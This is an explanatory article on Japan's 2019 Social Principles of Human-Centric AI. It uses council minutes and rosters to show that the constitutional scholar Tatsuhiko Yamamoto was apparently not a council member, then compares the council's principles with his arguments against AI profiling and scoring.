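# Tatsuhiko Yamamoto and Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

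## The council and what its records show about Yamamoto's membership

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI are a non-binding text from March 2019 in which the Japanese government set out how society should use artificial intelligence. The seven principles cover matters from privacy to fair competition and rest on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. A council at the Cabinet Office wrote them between May 2018 and February 2019.

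Tatsuhiko Yamamoto is a professor at Keio University Law School in Tokyo who writes on constitutional law, privacy and AI. Yamamoto was born in 1976, studied at Keio and holds a doctorate in law, according to the Science Council of Japan's *Profile / 略歴*, a short speaker's biography. Yamamoto's books include *AI and the Constitution* and *Thoughts on Privacy Rights*. Much of Yamamoto's work starts from Article 13 of Japan's constitution, which guarantees every person respect as an individual.

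The surviving evidence suggests that Yamamoto was not a member of the council, though his scholarly record and seats on several government committees would make him an obvious candidate. His name is missing from the attendance lists of six meetings between May 2018 and February 2019, and from a full roster of April 2023.

### How the council worked

The council first met on 8 May 2018, when its secretariat went through the operating rules, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). Senior officials from the Cabinet Office and five ministries jointly convened the council, which sat under the AI Technology Strategy Council, the government's steering body for AI. Yuichiro Anzai, the head of that parent body, chose Osamu Sudoh, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, as chair. Sudoh chose the vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano, who ran Sony Computer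 Science Laboratories and led an AI task force at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

The council's task was to write principles that Japan could present to the G7 and the OECD. Japan had presented draft principles for AI developers to the G7 communications ministers in 2016, and in September 2017 G7 ministers endorsed the vision of "human-centric AI" from which the council took its name. The OECD was working towards a recommendation on AI in 2019. Sudoh and another member, Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, sat on the expert group drafting it, according to the Cabinet Office's *第７回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), the minutes of the council's seventh meeting. They could therefore bring the council's ideas into the OECD text.

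Industry had a strong presence on the council. The attendance list for the first meeting has 19 names, including executives or researchers from Yahoo Japan, Toyota, Hitachi, the insurer Sompo Japan and the machine-learning company Preferred Networks. Others came from public research institutes and the University of Tokyo. The Japan Medical Association had a seat, as did Noriko Kondo, who ran a group concerned with technology for older people. Kitano told the meeting that Japan was like a football team losing 5–0 away from home, and that principles would be worthless if Japanese industry lost. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, disagreed. He said the text was meant for the world, so the council had little need to discuss whether Japan was winning.

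Keio's law professor on the council was Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher. Ohya warned the other members not to fear legislation too much. Ohya argued that if an unregulated technology causes a sudden scandal, the public may demand harsh rules that take years to loosen, as had threatened to happen with drones, and that a modest law passed in advance can prevent this.

The council nevertheless chose soft law, meaning principles and guidelines that aim to steer conduct without legal penalties. Sudoh had to defend the choice in public after the business newspaper *Nikkei* reported on its front page on 27 November 2018 that the principles would demand accountability from companies, and mentioned legislation. He told the eighth meeting that neither the government nor the council's leaders had any such plan, according to the Cabinet Office's *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018). When the Medical Association's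 member, Yutaka Hatori, asked whether anyone could be punished for a breach, Sudoh replied that the text set out ideals, which others should turn into guidelines.

The members discussed an outline of the principles in October 2018, a fuller draft in note form in November, and continuous prose in December. The public could comment from 15 January to 14 February 2019. By the last meeting, on 28 February, the government had moved the council under a committee of ministers chaired by the chief cabinet secretary, so that the principles could become the position of the whole government. The minutes of that meeting, the Cabinet Office's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019), also use a slightly shorter name for the council, without the Japanese word for "study" or "review". The final text followed in March.

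### The attendance lists

The official roster was an annex to the operating rules. At the first meeting the secretariat referred members to it without reading it out, so the evidence of membership comes mainly from the attendance lists. These are fairly good evidence because they have separate headings for the chairs and members, for ministry officials, for observers and for outside speakers. When a member sent a substitute, the list gives both names.

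| Meeting | Date | Chairs and members listed | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 May 2018 | 19 | Mandate; existing principles in Japan and abroad |
| 4 | 31 July 2018 | 18 | Talks by Microsoft, IBM and Google |
| 6 | 2 October 2018 | 21 | Outline of the text |
| 7 | 6 November 2018 | 20 | First draft, in note form |
| 8 | 13 December 2018 | 17 | Draft in full prose |
| 9 | 28 February 2019 | 14 | Public comments and final changes |

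The counts include members who sent a substitute. Yamamoto does not appear under any heading on these lists. The table does not show who attended the second, third or fifth meetings.

Yamamoto does not appear in the records of any of the six meetings in the table. Absence alone probably does not explain this, because members who missed meetings tend to appear somewhere in the records. Toshio Iwamoto of the IT company NTT Data and Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo first attended in July, according to the Cabinet Office's *第４回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), and Iwamoto apologised for having been too busy before. Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher, is not on the July attendance list, but had sent in a written opinion, which the list of meeting papers labels as a member's. Yamakawa was attending by October, according to the Cabinet Office's *第６回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018).

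The Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議」議長、副議長及び構成員について* (2023) lists all 24 members as of 1 April 2023, 20 of whom are among the 25 who appear in the six lists in the table. The two Keio professors on the roster are Ohya and Kazuto Ataka, whom the 2018 lists place at Yahoo. Yamamoto is not on it. Five of the earlier members had left by then, so the roster does not rule out that Yamamoto belonged in 2018 and also left. It is possible but unlikely that Yamamoto was a member throughout the period of the six meetings, since that would mean missing all of them, never sending a substitute, and leaving before 2023. The 2018 annex would be the best check.

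A person can also influence a council from outside, as an invited expert or a correspondent, but Yamamoto was not involved in the July presentations, the October briefing or the July written opinions. The outside speakers in July came from three American technology companies, and a labour ministry official briefed the members on AI and employment in October. The written opinions listed among the July papers came from council members Kitano, Hiroshi Nakagawa, Shinnosuke Fukuoka and Yamakawa.

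Yamamoto's name does not appear in the evidence of who drafted the text either. Sudoh thanked the members who had written the December draft, and the discussion that day identified several of them: Nakagawa and Hirano for the passage on people, Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Satoshi Sekiguchi for the principle on innovation, and Hori for a change to the wording on constitutional rights.

Attendance lists do not show every way someone could have influenced the principles. Much of the writing happened between meetings. Sudoh mentioned receiving new wording from Sekiguchi at three in the morning on the day of the December meeting and replying at about six. Nakagawa and Hori both passed on points they had discussed with Ema, who was absent that day. A member could also have called a constitutional scholar at another faculty, or read one of Yamamoto's books, without it appearing in the minutes.

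The records of the public consultation have a similar gap. The consultation drew 115 comments, 92 from ten organisations and 23 from eight individuals. The secretariat's summary for the council named companies such as Intel and Salesforce but none of the individuals. Yamamoto may have been one of the eight, but there is no reason to think so, and even if the council had accepted a comment from him, that would not have made him a member.

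### Yamamoto's government posts

Yamamoto did advise the government on AI, in other rooms. The Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto*, a speaker's page at the United Nations forum on internet policy, lists three memberships:

- the "AI Governance Committee" of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications
- a committee on trade conditions on digital platforms, run by that ministry with the economy ministry and the competition authority
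- a communications ministry committee on accrediting "information agencies"

The Science Council's biography adds three posts as chair. Two were at the communications ministry, for a study group on digital literacy and a working group on the integrity of online information. The third was at the Digital Agency, for a group on international data governance. Neither biography dates any of these posts, and neither includes the Cabinet Office council. That omission is only weak evidence that Yamamoto was not a member, because short biographies are selective. The Science Council's, for example, also leaves out the AI Governance Committee.

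The economy ministry's roster *AI 原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会 委員名簿* lists Yamamoto in a seventh post, as a member of an expert group on how to put AI principles into practice. The group also included Fukuoka, the attorney on the Cabinet Office council, and Kenzaburo Tamaru, who had spoken to the council for Microsoft. The roster is undated, but the group's subject suggests that the Social Principles already existed when it met. The ministry's guidelines on the same subject reached version 1.1 in January 2022, according to a ministry official's slides, *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (Iino, 2024).

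The AI Governance Committee matters most here because the communications ministry has a committee of that name under its Conference toward AI Network Society, an expert body that the ministry set up in October 2016. The ministry's November 2025 roster, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員* (2025), lists Hirano as the committee's chair and Ohya as deputy. The evidence for Yamamoto's seat is the forum's speaker page, which gives no start or end date.

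The conference and the Cabinet Office council are easy to confuse. Sudoh chaired both. At the council's fourth meeting, a communications ministry official presented the conference's 2018 report, and Sudoh, as chair, pointed out that it came from another body Sudoh led. The communications ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2023), the conference's June 2023 roster, shares at least six names with the council's April 2023 roster: Sudoh, Hirano, Iwamoto, Ohya, Kondo and Ryota Kanai, who runs the AI company Araya. Sudoh still headed the conference in November 2025, according to the communications ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025).

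But the conference wrote for people who build or use AI systems, while the council wrote for society at large, and above all for legislators and public administrators. The conference published draft guidelines for developers in July 2017 and ten draft principles for use in July 2018. Iino's timeline lists the ministry's finished guidelines on use in August 2019, separately from the Cabinet Office's Social Principles. Hirano, who belonged to both bodies, asked the council in November 2018 to keep its section on development and use short because the conference had already spent a year or two on the subject. Sudoh and Kitano agreed.

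If anyone has mistaken Yamamoto for a council member, this overlap is a likely reason. Yamamoto sat on an AI committee of the communications ministry, and Sudoh chaired the body above it. A reader who knows this could confuse the committee with the council that Sudoh chaired at the Cabinet Office. The economy ministry's group could lead to the same mistake because its title includes "AI principles", and so could the presence of a different Keio law professor on the council. This is all inference, since no document shows anyone making the error.

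## How the council wrote the principles on dignity, privacy, fairness and accountability

The government adopted the Social Principles on 29 March 2019. The Cabinet Office's English version, *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, lists the council's 25 members as of February 2019 in an appendix. Yamamoto is not among them, which confirms what the attendance lists suggested.

The text has three layers. At the top are the basic philosophies, which are the three values of dignity, diversity and sustainability. Next comes the vision of an AI-Ready society, whose people, companies, laws and data are ready for AI. Everyone would know enough about AI to use it at work and at home, for example, and companies would plan their business around it. The seven principles follow:

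- **Human-centric:** AI must not infringe basic rights, and people must decide for themselves how to use it.
- **Education and literacy:** everyone, from small children to the elderly, should be able to learn about AI.
- **Privacy:** nobody should suffer because others use their personal data in ways they do not want.
- **Security:** society should weigh AI's benefits against its risks, and should not depend on one AI system or a few.
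- **Fair competition:** countries and companies that dominate AI must not exploit that position to gather data unfairly.
- **Fairness, accountability and transparency:** AI must not lead to unjust discrimination, and people must be able to get a suitable explanation.
- **Innovation:** universities, companies and governments should work together across borders, and the Japanese government must reform rules that hold AI back.

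The principles are mainly for legislators and public bodies, but parts of them apply to "each stakeholder", which includes companies. A separate passage of only two paragraphs recommends that developers and businesses draw up and follow their own principles, based on the council's.

The council declined to define AI strictly and applied the principles to "highly complex information systems in general". This choice goes back to Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks. In a written opinion for the first meeting, he separated three meanings of AI: human-like general intelligence, large networks of information systems, and statistical machine learning. At the third meeting, on 5 July 2018, he proposed using the broad meaning of complex information systems, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Koichi Hori agreed because he expected other kinds of AI to appear soon alongside machine learning.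 Under the broad meaning, the principles would cover a system for scoring loan applicants even if it used no machine learning.

### Why write principles at all?

Yutaka Matsuo, like Kitano, put industrial success first. He headed the Japan Deep Learning Association and had chaired the ethics committee of Japan's main academic society for AI, which published an ethics code in 2017. He told the first meeting that his work on ethics had convinced him that principles were pointless unless Japan won in industry, and that Japan had perhaps already lost. According to the minutes, he also complained that people often discussed AI without understanding the technology.

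Ohya thought other countries would ignore Japan if it justified its proposed principles by saying they helped Japanese companies. The council therefore had to find attractive language that other countries could accept and that still suited Japan's interests.

In July Kitano said companies that knew which ethical lines they must not cross could move as fast as possible everywhere else, and that this was the only reason to write the principles. He called it Japan's last chance to compete.

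At the same meeting, the secretariat gave members a first draft on paper. The public did not receive it, so the minutes contain only a spoken summary by Takao Nitta, the Cabinet Office official who presented it. Sudoh also invited members to email further comments, which do not appear in the minutes. It is therefore hard to tell from the minutes who wrote a given sentence, though they are a good record of who raised a point at the meeting.

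Nitta's summary had six philosophies, the last of which was that Japan needed a competitive industry and should use AI "aggressively". When Shinnosuke Fukuoka asked whether this meant attacking someone, Nitta replied that it only meant "actively". Ryota Kanai thought the draft looked like another list like those other bodies had published, and he wanted a higher idea from which the rest would follow. Hori suggested that Japan stress diversity so that a few large companies would not dominate the world.

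By the time of the public consultation, the six philosophies had become three, which included diversity but not competitiveness. The industrial argument remained in the principle on innovation, however, and the government presented the principles as one part of a wider AI strategy. The science minister's slides of March 2019 put them under the heading "ethics", while the strategy's goals include making Japan a world leader in applying AI to industry.

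### Dignity

In the passage on dignity, the council rejected a society that, for the sake of efficiency and convenience, depends too much on AI or uses it to control how people behave. It wanted people to use AI as a tool to do more creative and rewarding work. Under the human-centric principle, the use of AI must not infringe the basic rights guaranteed by the constitution and international norms. The council also wanted safeguards against people using AI to manipulate the decisions of others.

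Before the council was formed, a Cabinet Office panel that met in 2016 and 2017 had warned that AI might manipulate people's feelings, beliefs and actions without their knowledge, or rank and sort people. Nitta presented the panel's report at the council's first meeting.

Maruyama took the idea much further at the second meeting, on 1 June 2018. He argued that democracy and capitalism both assume people have free will, but that whoever controls the flow of data can increasingly steer what people do. He gave the example of China, where personal credit ratings affected how people could take part in society. He feared that such methods might become the basis of a political system to rival democracy. He therefore wanted some check on companies and governments that exploit human weaknesses, according to the minutes.

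Kanai shared the concern but was less sure of the answer. He said that people might be happier if someone used their data to guide them well, and that some societies might accept this. He thought the question was more about which values a society wants to keep than about technology.

In July Maruyama gave an example of a possible rule, modelled on cigarette warnings. It would require a web page to tell readers if it was designed to influence them in ways they would hardly notice. He did not expect anyone to adopt the rule, and the council did not. But in the final text the council opposed controlling behaviour and manipulating decisions. This is close to what Maruyama had argued for, and he seems the most likely source within the council.

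Nitta's July summary ended with a society that respects "human dignity and individual autonomy". The final text keeps dignity but does not mention individual autonomy by name. It comes closest in the rule that people must decide for themselves how to use AI.

The other change was to the July draft's description of a society that did not fear AI too much. Susumu Hirano pointed out that no comparable international document mentioned fear, and said it would be better to warn against depending on AI too much, a phrase Nitta had used in his talk. The final text has only the warning about dependence. The Cabinet Office's *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則」及び「ＡＩ戦略2019(有識者提案)」について* (2019) opens its summary of the seven principles with the same warning. It is a set of slides from April of that year.

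The sentence on constitutional rights probably came later. Nitta did not mention it in July, and it stayed the same after Hori's change to the December draft.

### Privacy

The privacy principle starts from profiling. AI can sometimes estimate people's politics, finances and tastes very accurately from data about what they do, so the council thought that such data might need more care than ordinary personal information. Under the principle, AI services that use personal data, including the government's, should not infringe anyone's freedom, dignity or equality, and people should have a real say in how AI systems handle their private data. Protection depends on how sensitive the data are, so beliefs, medical history and criminal records need more than facts that are already partly public.

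Hiroshi Nakagawa, of the research institute RIKEN, suggested at the first meeting that everyone might have a trusted AI agent to hold their data throughout their lives and deal with companies for them. Yasuo Kuniyoshi supported the idea because it would let individuals decide who gets their data. At the next meeting, Nakagawa added that Japan would need something like the right to data portability in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people take their data from one company to another. He said that without such a right, returning data to individuals would remain a slogan.

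Others thought privacy was already hindering the use of data. Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan blamed confused arguments about privacy and, in part, the small number of Japanese people who had studied mathematics and science. Yutaka Hatori of the Japan Medical Association complained that doctors had to ask patients one by one for permission to share records, and that some refused out of suspicion. One city's rules kept its hospitals from contributing to cancer statistics. He thought public health should come before control over personal information.

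The final text is a compromise. It gives people "substantial" involvement in how AI handles their data, but not ownership of it or a right to move it elsewhere. It also leaves the balance between using and protecting data to Japanese culture and common understanding, which could justify almost any balance.

In July Nakagawa also drew attention to Article 22 of the GDPR, under which people need not accept certain decisions made by automated processing alone, including profiling. The council did not include a right to refuse such decisions, or to have a human reconsider them, in the Social Principles.

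### Fairness

The sixth principle combines fairness, accountability and transparency. The council wrote that AI must be designed to treat everyone fairly, without unjust discrimination on grounds such as race, gender, nationality, age, political belief or religion. Elsewhere, it wrote that people should know that statistics, social conditions and malicious users can introduce bias into data.

Kitano told the first meeting that fairness had been the hardest issue at the Partnership on AI, a group founded by American technology companies. Kuniyoshi explained that a system that learns from real data will reproduce the bias in the data. A fairer system has to learn something the data do not show, and he said no technology could yet do this. Tomoyuki Higuchi, a statistician, similarly said in July that the bias depends on how people collect and sample the data, so it is easy to object to but difficult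 to remove.

The July draft already included freedom from discrimination caused by biased data, but Fukuoka asked for a clearer commitment not to make bias worse, since racial discrimination was a very important issue abroad even if Japanese people seldom discussed it. Sudoh replied that the problem went beyond race and could involve income or medical history. The final list includes neither income nor medical history, although it is open-ended.

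The Japanese text protects people in general from discrimination that results from the use of AI, but the English version protects "people who use AI". Someone whom a bank turns down after an automated credit check has not used any AI, so the English wording could exclude the people most at risk. This is probably a mistake in translating the Japanese text, which is the version the government adopted.

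### Accountability

Under the same principle, people must be able to get a suitable explanation, for example that AI is in use, how its operators obtain and use data, and how they ensure that the results are sound. There should also be opportunities for open discussion where necessary. The examples do not include the reasons for a particular decision, which a rejected applicant would most want to know.

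The minutes suggest why the council was so cautious. At the first meeting, Nakagawa doubted that anyone could account for what AI does, especially when many systems interact, as when trading programs cause sudden market crashes. Developers who could not explain their systems might be held liable for every fault, which could discourage them from building anything. He suggested using other AI systems to watch for danger and give warnings.

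At the second meeting, Ohya approached the problem through liability. He began from the idea that accidents will happen and that the law should decide in advance who will bear the loss. Otherwise, the victim usually bears it. He thought the public would not accept this, because people tend to sympathise with victims. They had even supported heavier penalties for careless driving, although any driver is about as likely to cause such an accident as to suffer one.

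Ordinary negligence law makes people pay for harm that they could have foreseen and avoided. Ohya argued that AI weakens both conditions. Machine learning makes a system's behaviour hard to foresee, and networked systems may act too fast for anyone to stop them. He listed several alternatives:

- better rules for sharing losses
- compulsory insurance, as for cars
- liability without fault, as for nuclear accidents
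- criminal penalties

The choice would depend on what was at stake, with more protection for life than for money.

The July draft touched on this briefly, describing a society where victims of unexpected accidents did not have to suffer in silence. The final text states that those who develop, provide and use AI should share responsibility according to the nature of the problem, but it leaves almost all of Ohya's questions unanswered.

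The word "accountability" came up in July, when Hirano said that legal scholars normally grouped it with transparency and fairness, which the draft mentioned. The final principle has all three in its title, so he probably influenced it. He also asked why the draft omitted controllability, which was in the communications ministry's guidelines for developers. Controllability did not become one of the seven principles.

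Nakagawa worried that people would use the word as an excuse to stop thinking. He said an explanation was not enough unless the person who received it could accept it. Sudoh asked whether this was realistic, given that professors never all agree in a faculty meeting. Hirano compared it with medical consent, where doctors must inform patients but cannot make sure they understand everything. He added that too many warnings are dangerous because people stop reading them. Nakagawa agreed there had to be a limit.

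Maruyama thought the problem was more basic, because a person may not understand a deep learning system's calculation even though engineers can trace every step. He said society would have to accept that it was using systems nobody could fully understand or control. The final wording lets the explanation vary with the circumstances, so the council did not have to settle this argument.

### The public consultation

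The council had settled most of the text before the public saw it. The consultation draft and the Japanese final text have the same passages on dignity and constitutional rights, word for word. The main changes on the other matters were these:

| Subject | Consultation draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to privacy | AI can reveal sensitive facts about people, which may call for extra care | The same, but not all AI raises the risk, and the care needed depends on how sensitive the data are |
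| Protection from harm | No general provision in the privacy principle | Technical and other safeguards where AI could raise the risk of harm to individuals |
| Explanations | Suited to the situation | Suited to the use and the situation |
| Trust | In AI and its data | In AI and its data or algorithms |
| People who struggle to be heard | An addition to the stakeholders | Among the stakeholders |

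A technology company would welcome the privacy principle's new reminder that not all AI is risky, but the new safeguards could mean more work for the company. Comparing the versions does not show who asked for either change. Either could have come from an outside comment or from a council member.

The final Japanese text also gained a footnote about a draft set of EU ethics guidelines. The EU's experts had listed several serious concerns on which they could not agree, including hidden AI systems, autonomous weapons, and identifying or scoring citizens without their consent. The footnote describes these as matters for Japan to consider in future as necessary. The English version omits the footnote, so foreign readers would not know that the Japanese government had left open the question of scoring citizens, one of Yamamoto's main concerns.

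## What Yamamoto argued about AI and the constitution

Yamamoto uses a story about a student looking for a job to explain the danger of scoring people. The story opens his slides *憲法調和的なAI社会は可能か？* ("Is an AI society in harmony with the constitution possible?"), which are on the communications ministry's website. He thinks such a society is possible if lawmakers put some information off limits and people can challenge the predictions that affect them.

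The slides are undated and do not name a meeting, but they cite an American court ruling from 2016, so they date from that year or later. The label "document 2" suggests that Yamamoto presented them to a government committee. He attended a joint meeting of two subcommittees of the Conference toward AI Network Society as a member on 3 July 2018, but document 2 at that meeting was a briefing by officials, according to the communications ministry's minutes, *環境整備分科会・影響評価分科会 合同分科会（第６回）議事概要* (2018). The Yamamoto named in the conference's own list of meetings from around that time was a different member, from Fujitsu.

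Yamamoto edited *AI and the Constitution*, a 2018 collection of essays, and his first chapter begins with a job-hunting story. He had already used that story in an earlier book, as Akemi Yokota of Chiba University pointed out in a 2019 review, *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学*. Yamamoto was therefore making his argument in public before the council finished its work, and probably before it first met.

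### The student in the virtual slum

In the slides, a telecoms company uses AI to predict how well each applicant will suit the firm and keeps its method secret. The company rejects a final-year university student, who then learns that the system also uses information from outside the application form, such as social media. The student wonders whether the reason was an online friendship with a campaigner, or having liked a photo of a foreign dissident a few years earlier.

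The student graduates, works in a fast-food restaurant and applies again the next year. The company rejects the student again, and so do two other firms with the same system. When the student asks the first company how it reached its decision, it refuses to explain because the method is a trade secret. The student then moves between low-paid jobs at employers that do not use such systems. At 30, the student asks a bank for a loan to start a business. The bank's AI system rejects the application, again without a reason, and the years of low-paid work may have contributed to the rejection.

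Yamamoto calls the position of such people a virtual slum. They are also isolated, because the student has heard that contact with others in that position lowers a person's score. At the end, a health service that monitors the student's daily life sends a warning of depression, and the student loses the will to live.

The story is hypothetical, and the harm in it comes mainly from repeated rejection. One unfair rejection matters less if the next employer judges differently. Ayumi Yamori, a consultant at Deloitte Tohmatsu, made this point in a feature on AI in personnel work in the magazine *Works* (2019). Lenders and landlords in Japan used different standards, so someone who could not get a loan could still rent a flat. A shared score would remove that second chance. Yamori's team projected that 340 to 540 million people in the G20 countries could end up in virtual slums.

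Fumiaki Kobayashi, a member of parliament for the governing Liberal Democratic Party, was less worried. He discussed AI with Yamamoto and others in December 2018 at a roundtable that Keio published as *How to Create a Free and Fair Society Amidst AI Networking* (2019). He said that human interviewers are biased too, which is why companies use several of them, and that companies could likewise use several AI systems with different biases. This would help the student only if employers bought different systems.

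Yamamoto also argued that automated hiring makes it harder for applicants to work out why they were rejected, which they need to know to improve their chances next time. Employers had never given reasons, he said, but they had so little information that applicants could usually guess. Guessing is much harder when a system uses thousands of details. He told the roundtable that one company's recruitment app even recorded how applicants moved their fingers while answering questions.

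### Respect for the individual

In *AI and the Constitution* Yamamoto divides Article 13's respect for the individual into four layers, according to Yokota:

1. **Human dignity:** the state must protect people's lives and physical safety.
2. **Freedom from the group:** others must judge people as individuals, and not by a group they belong to.
3. **Autonomy:** people must be able to plan their own lives.
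4. **Diversity:** others must respect the different choices that people make.

Yamamoto considers the second and third layers the core of the principle, and he thinks these are the two that profiling threatens. In his interview with *Works*, he compared profiling to Japan's old status system, under which a farmer's child had to become a farmer. An AI system sorts people into segments, or groups with similar attributes, and predicts what members of each segment will probably do. However small the segment, the prediction is about the group. Yamamoto calls the result a "data double" and argues that it always differs from the real person. Some of what matters about people never becomes data, such as what they say about their boss to a colleague in the office toilets.

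Yamamoto thinks society should resist what he calls the "More Data" principle, the idea that more data would make the double more accurate, partly because following it would erode privacy. He also bases two objections on rulings by Japan's Supreme Court. In 1994 the court recognised that a man whose old conviction had appeared in a non-fiction book had an interest in rebuilding his life undisturbed. Yamamoto infers that people may need a right to erase old data that would otherwise count against them forever.

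The second ruling, from 2013, struck down a law that gave children born outside marriage a smaller inheritance. The court reasoned that children should not suffer for something they could neither choose nor change. The same reasoning could apply to genes, even if genetic data made predictions more accurate. Insurers consider it fair to charge people according to their real risk, but under the constitution as Yamamoto reads it, it can be unfair to treat someone worse because of an accurate fact about them.

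This is probably his most important point, because the problem would remain even if better engineering eliminated every mistaken prediction.

### What he wanted the law to do

Japan's data protection law requires companies to get consent before acquiring sensitive information, such as someone's medical history. Companies can get round this by profiling people, for example by inferring an illness from shopping data. Yamamoto proposes that an inference should count as acquiring the information if people would be likely to take it as fact. He bases this on a 1964 ruling about the novel *After the Banquet*, in which a Tokyo court extended privacy protection to details that readers might believe were true.

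But stronger privacy has a drawback, which Yamamoto calls the privacy dilemma. When people keep their data to themselves, the resulting gaps may lead AI systems to treat them badly. Yokota retells an American example from the book, in which smartphone data were used to find roads that needed repair. The data came disproportionately from richer areas, so poorer areas risked getting fewer repairs. Collecting data without names would help, but the more details each record contains, the easier it is to work out whose it is.

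The last of Yamamoto's slides contains several proposals, all in note form:

- Lawmakers should decide which information AI systems must not look at, even if predictions become less accurate.
- "Algorithmic affirmative action" should correct for discrimination.
- People should have due process, meaning fair procedures that protect them from an unexplained fall like the student's.
- Lawyers should rethink the right to privacy, since a fully fair and accurate prediction might leave people with no privacy at all.

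He does not explain in the slides how much accuracy society should give up or who would run the affirmative action. He ends with the question "constitutional amendment?" and does not answer it.

In the book, he praises the EU's GDPR for limiting automated decisions and giving people a right to object to the use of their personal data. In his view, these rules require a "centaur" model, in which people and AI work together and make up for each other's weaknesses. He also supports data portability and "information banks" that would manage people's data according to their wishes.

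Yamamoto also discusses democracy in his slides. Personalised news can divide voters into groups that never see each other's opinions. Platforms can influence elections by choosing what to show to whom, which the American law professor Jonathan Zittrain calls digital gerrymandering. Yamamoto adds that people missing from big data are in a similar position to voters whose votes count for less.

Yamamoto told *Works* that he did not want to restrict the use of AI as such. Recruiters who must read thousands of forms get tired, he said, and AI could help them treat each applicant as an individual. At the roundtable he suggested that AI might also help disabled applicants, because human recruiters tend to see the disability first.

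### His view of "human-centric" AI

The roundtable took place on 17 December 2018, four days after the council had discussed a full prose version of its draft. Yamamoto's remarks there are the closest thing to a comment by him on the Social Principles from that time, although he did not mention the council. He praised the communications ministry's draft principles on using AI and the government's talk of human-centric and inclusive societies. But he said nobody had worked out in enough detail what "human-centric" meant.

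He gave credit scoring as an example. Judging people accurately and rewarding their efforts might be human-centric, but it would require constant surveillance. Letting people withhold information might be equally human-centric, but then the scores would be less accurate, and those who were good at presenting themselves would gain at the expense of those who had worked hard. Some people would rather leave tiresome decisions to AI, so even a highly automated society like China's might count as human-centric. When he asked his students whether they would prefer AI or a human to decide on their job applications, they split evenly.

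Yamamoto concluded that the government had to debate these trade-offs openly, and he thought a basic law on AI would be the best way to start. Kobayashi preferred guidelines until people had used the technology and seen what kind of society it made possible, and the council made much the same choice.

Yamamoto and Sudoh appeared in the *Works* feature in the autumn of 2019. Sudoh explained the Social Principles, while Yamamoto called transparency and accountability the most important principles for AI in personnel work. The magazine does not quote Yamamoto on the council's text.

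### His work since then

Yamamoto's recent work is more about the information people receive than the scores they are given. By October 2023 he had published proposals on the online information space with the engineer Fujio Toriumi, who took part in a University of Tokyo discussion, *座談会 AIと法* (2023). According to the Science Council of Japan, Yamamoto's later books include *The Dilemma of the Attention Economy* and *The Paradox of "Hyper-Individualism"*.

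Keio University set up the X Dignity Center, a research centre based in the humanities, in June 2024, as Yamamoto (2024) explains in *The Intersection of Science, Technology, and Humanities in Universities*. He is one of its four co-directors, and the university lists him as principal investigator from April 2026 to March 2029.

In early 2026, the centre released a proposal on the role of news organisations. According to Keio University (2026), it responds to the spread of plausible AI-made content and of videos that use false or libellous claims to attract attention. Yamamoto had discussed similar problems in September 2025 with Seiji Nagai of the advertising company Dentsu. Their conversation, republished as *Transcending the Dilemma of "Growth" and "Dignity"* (2026), deals with social division and the crisis of democracy.

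Yamamoto's emphasis has changed, but his basic position probably has not. Dignity is still central to his work, and he had already covered personalised news and elections in the slides. The centre's aims go further than his reading of Article 13, since they include the balanced development of "human, non-human, and machinic" life. However, these are the institution's aims, and Yamamoto may not have written them.

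### How the Social Principles compare

Yamamoto and the council worried about many of the same things, but he wanted more specific protection.

| Subject | Yamamoto | Social Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Group statistics should not decide a person's future | AI should not control behaviour or manipulate decisions |
| Privacy | Consent before companies infer sensitive facts; a way to erase old data | Extra care with such inferences; a real say for the person |
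| Fairness | Some data off limits, even if accurate | No unjust discrimination, but no forbidden data |
| Explanation | The data used, their weight, and the logic behind the result | The fact that AI is in use, how operators get and use data, and how they check results |
| Challenging a decision | A right to object and to involve a human | Open discussion where necessary |
| Democracy | Concern about personalised news and elections | No mention of either |

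In the student's case, the telecoms company should, under the Social Principles, tell applicants that it uses AI and where it gets their data. The student would then at least know that the company had considered social media. But the company would not have to explain why it rejected this student, and the student would have no right to a human decision. Since the principles are not binding, the student could not enforce even the disclosure about AI and data.

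The council did recognise the wider problem, writing in the Japanese text's passage on social systems that society must respond to inequality and social exclusion caused by AI. A virtual slum is a clear example of such exclusion. But the council's rule against discrimination might not help the student, because an algorithm created the student's segment, which may have nothing to do with race, religion or age. The rule's list of grounds is open-ended, so it is unclear whether such a segment would count.

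The council wanted both accuracy and a real say for individuals, but it did not discuss what should happen when these aims conflict. Yamamoto had asked the government to debate that question.

This gap exists partly because the council chose to leave detailed rules to others. Sudoh told *Works* that the council had set standards for those rules to meet. Yamamoto's proposals could be among those rules, since most are compatible with the principles.

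### Does the constitution apply to companies?

The student's complaint is against a telecoms company and a bank, but constitutions mainly bind governments. This is a serious problem for Yamamoto's approach, especially in hiring. In the Mitsubishi Plastics case of 1973, Japan's Supreme Court held that the constitution's guarantees of equality and freedom of thought do not apply directly between private parties, and that a company may refuse to hire people because of their beliefs. Even if the telecoms company had openly rejected the student for befriending a campaigner, the student might have lost in court.

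Yamamoto answers this objection in the introduction to *AI and the Constitution*. According to Yokota, he calls it one-sided to see the constitution only as a limit on the state, because the constitution also requires the state to uphold constitutional principles in the market. The EU offers a model. Yamamoto told *Works* that its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data and that the GDPR turns this protection into rules for companies.

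This is a good answer, but it makes his approach depend on parliament. The constitution can give lawmakers a reason to regulate scoring, but it does not specify which data to forbid or how detailed an explanation must be. Until they pass a law, the student has little to rely on. Enforceable rights therefore matter much more to Yamamoto's argument than they did to the council's.

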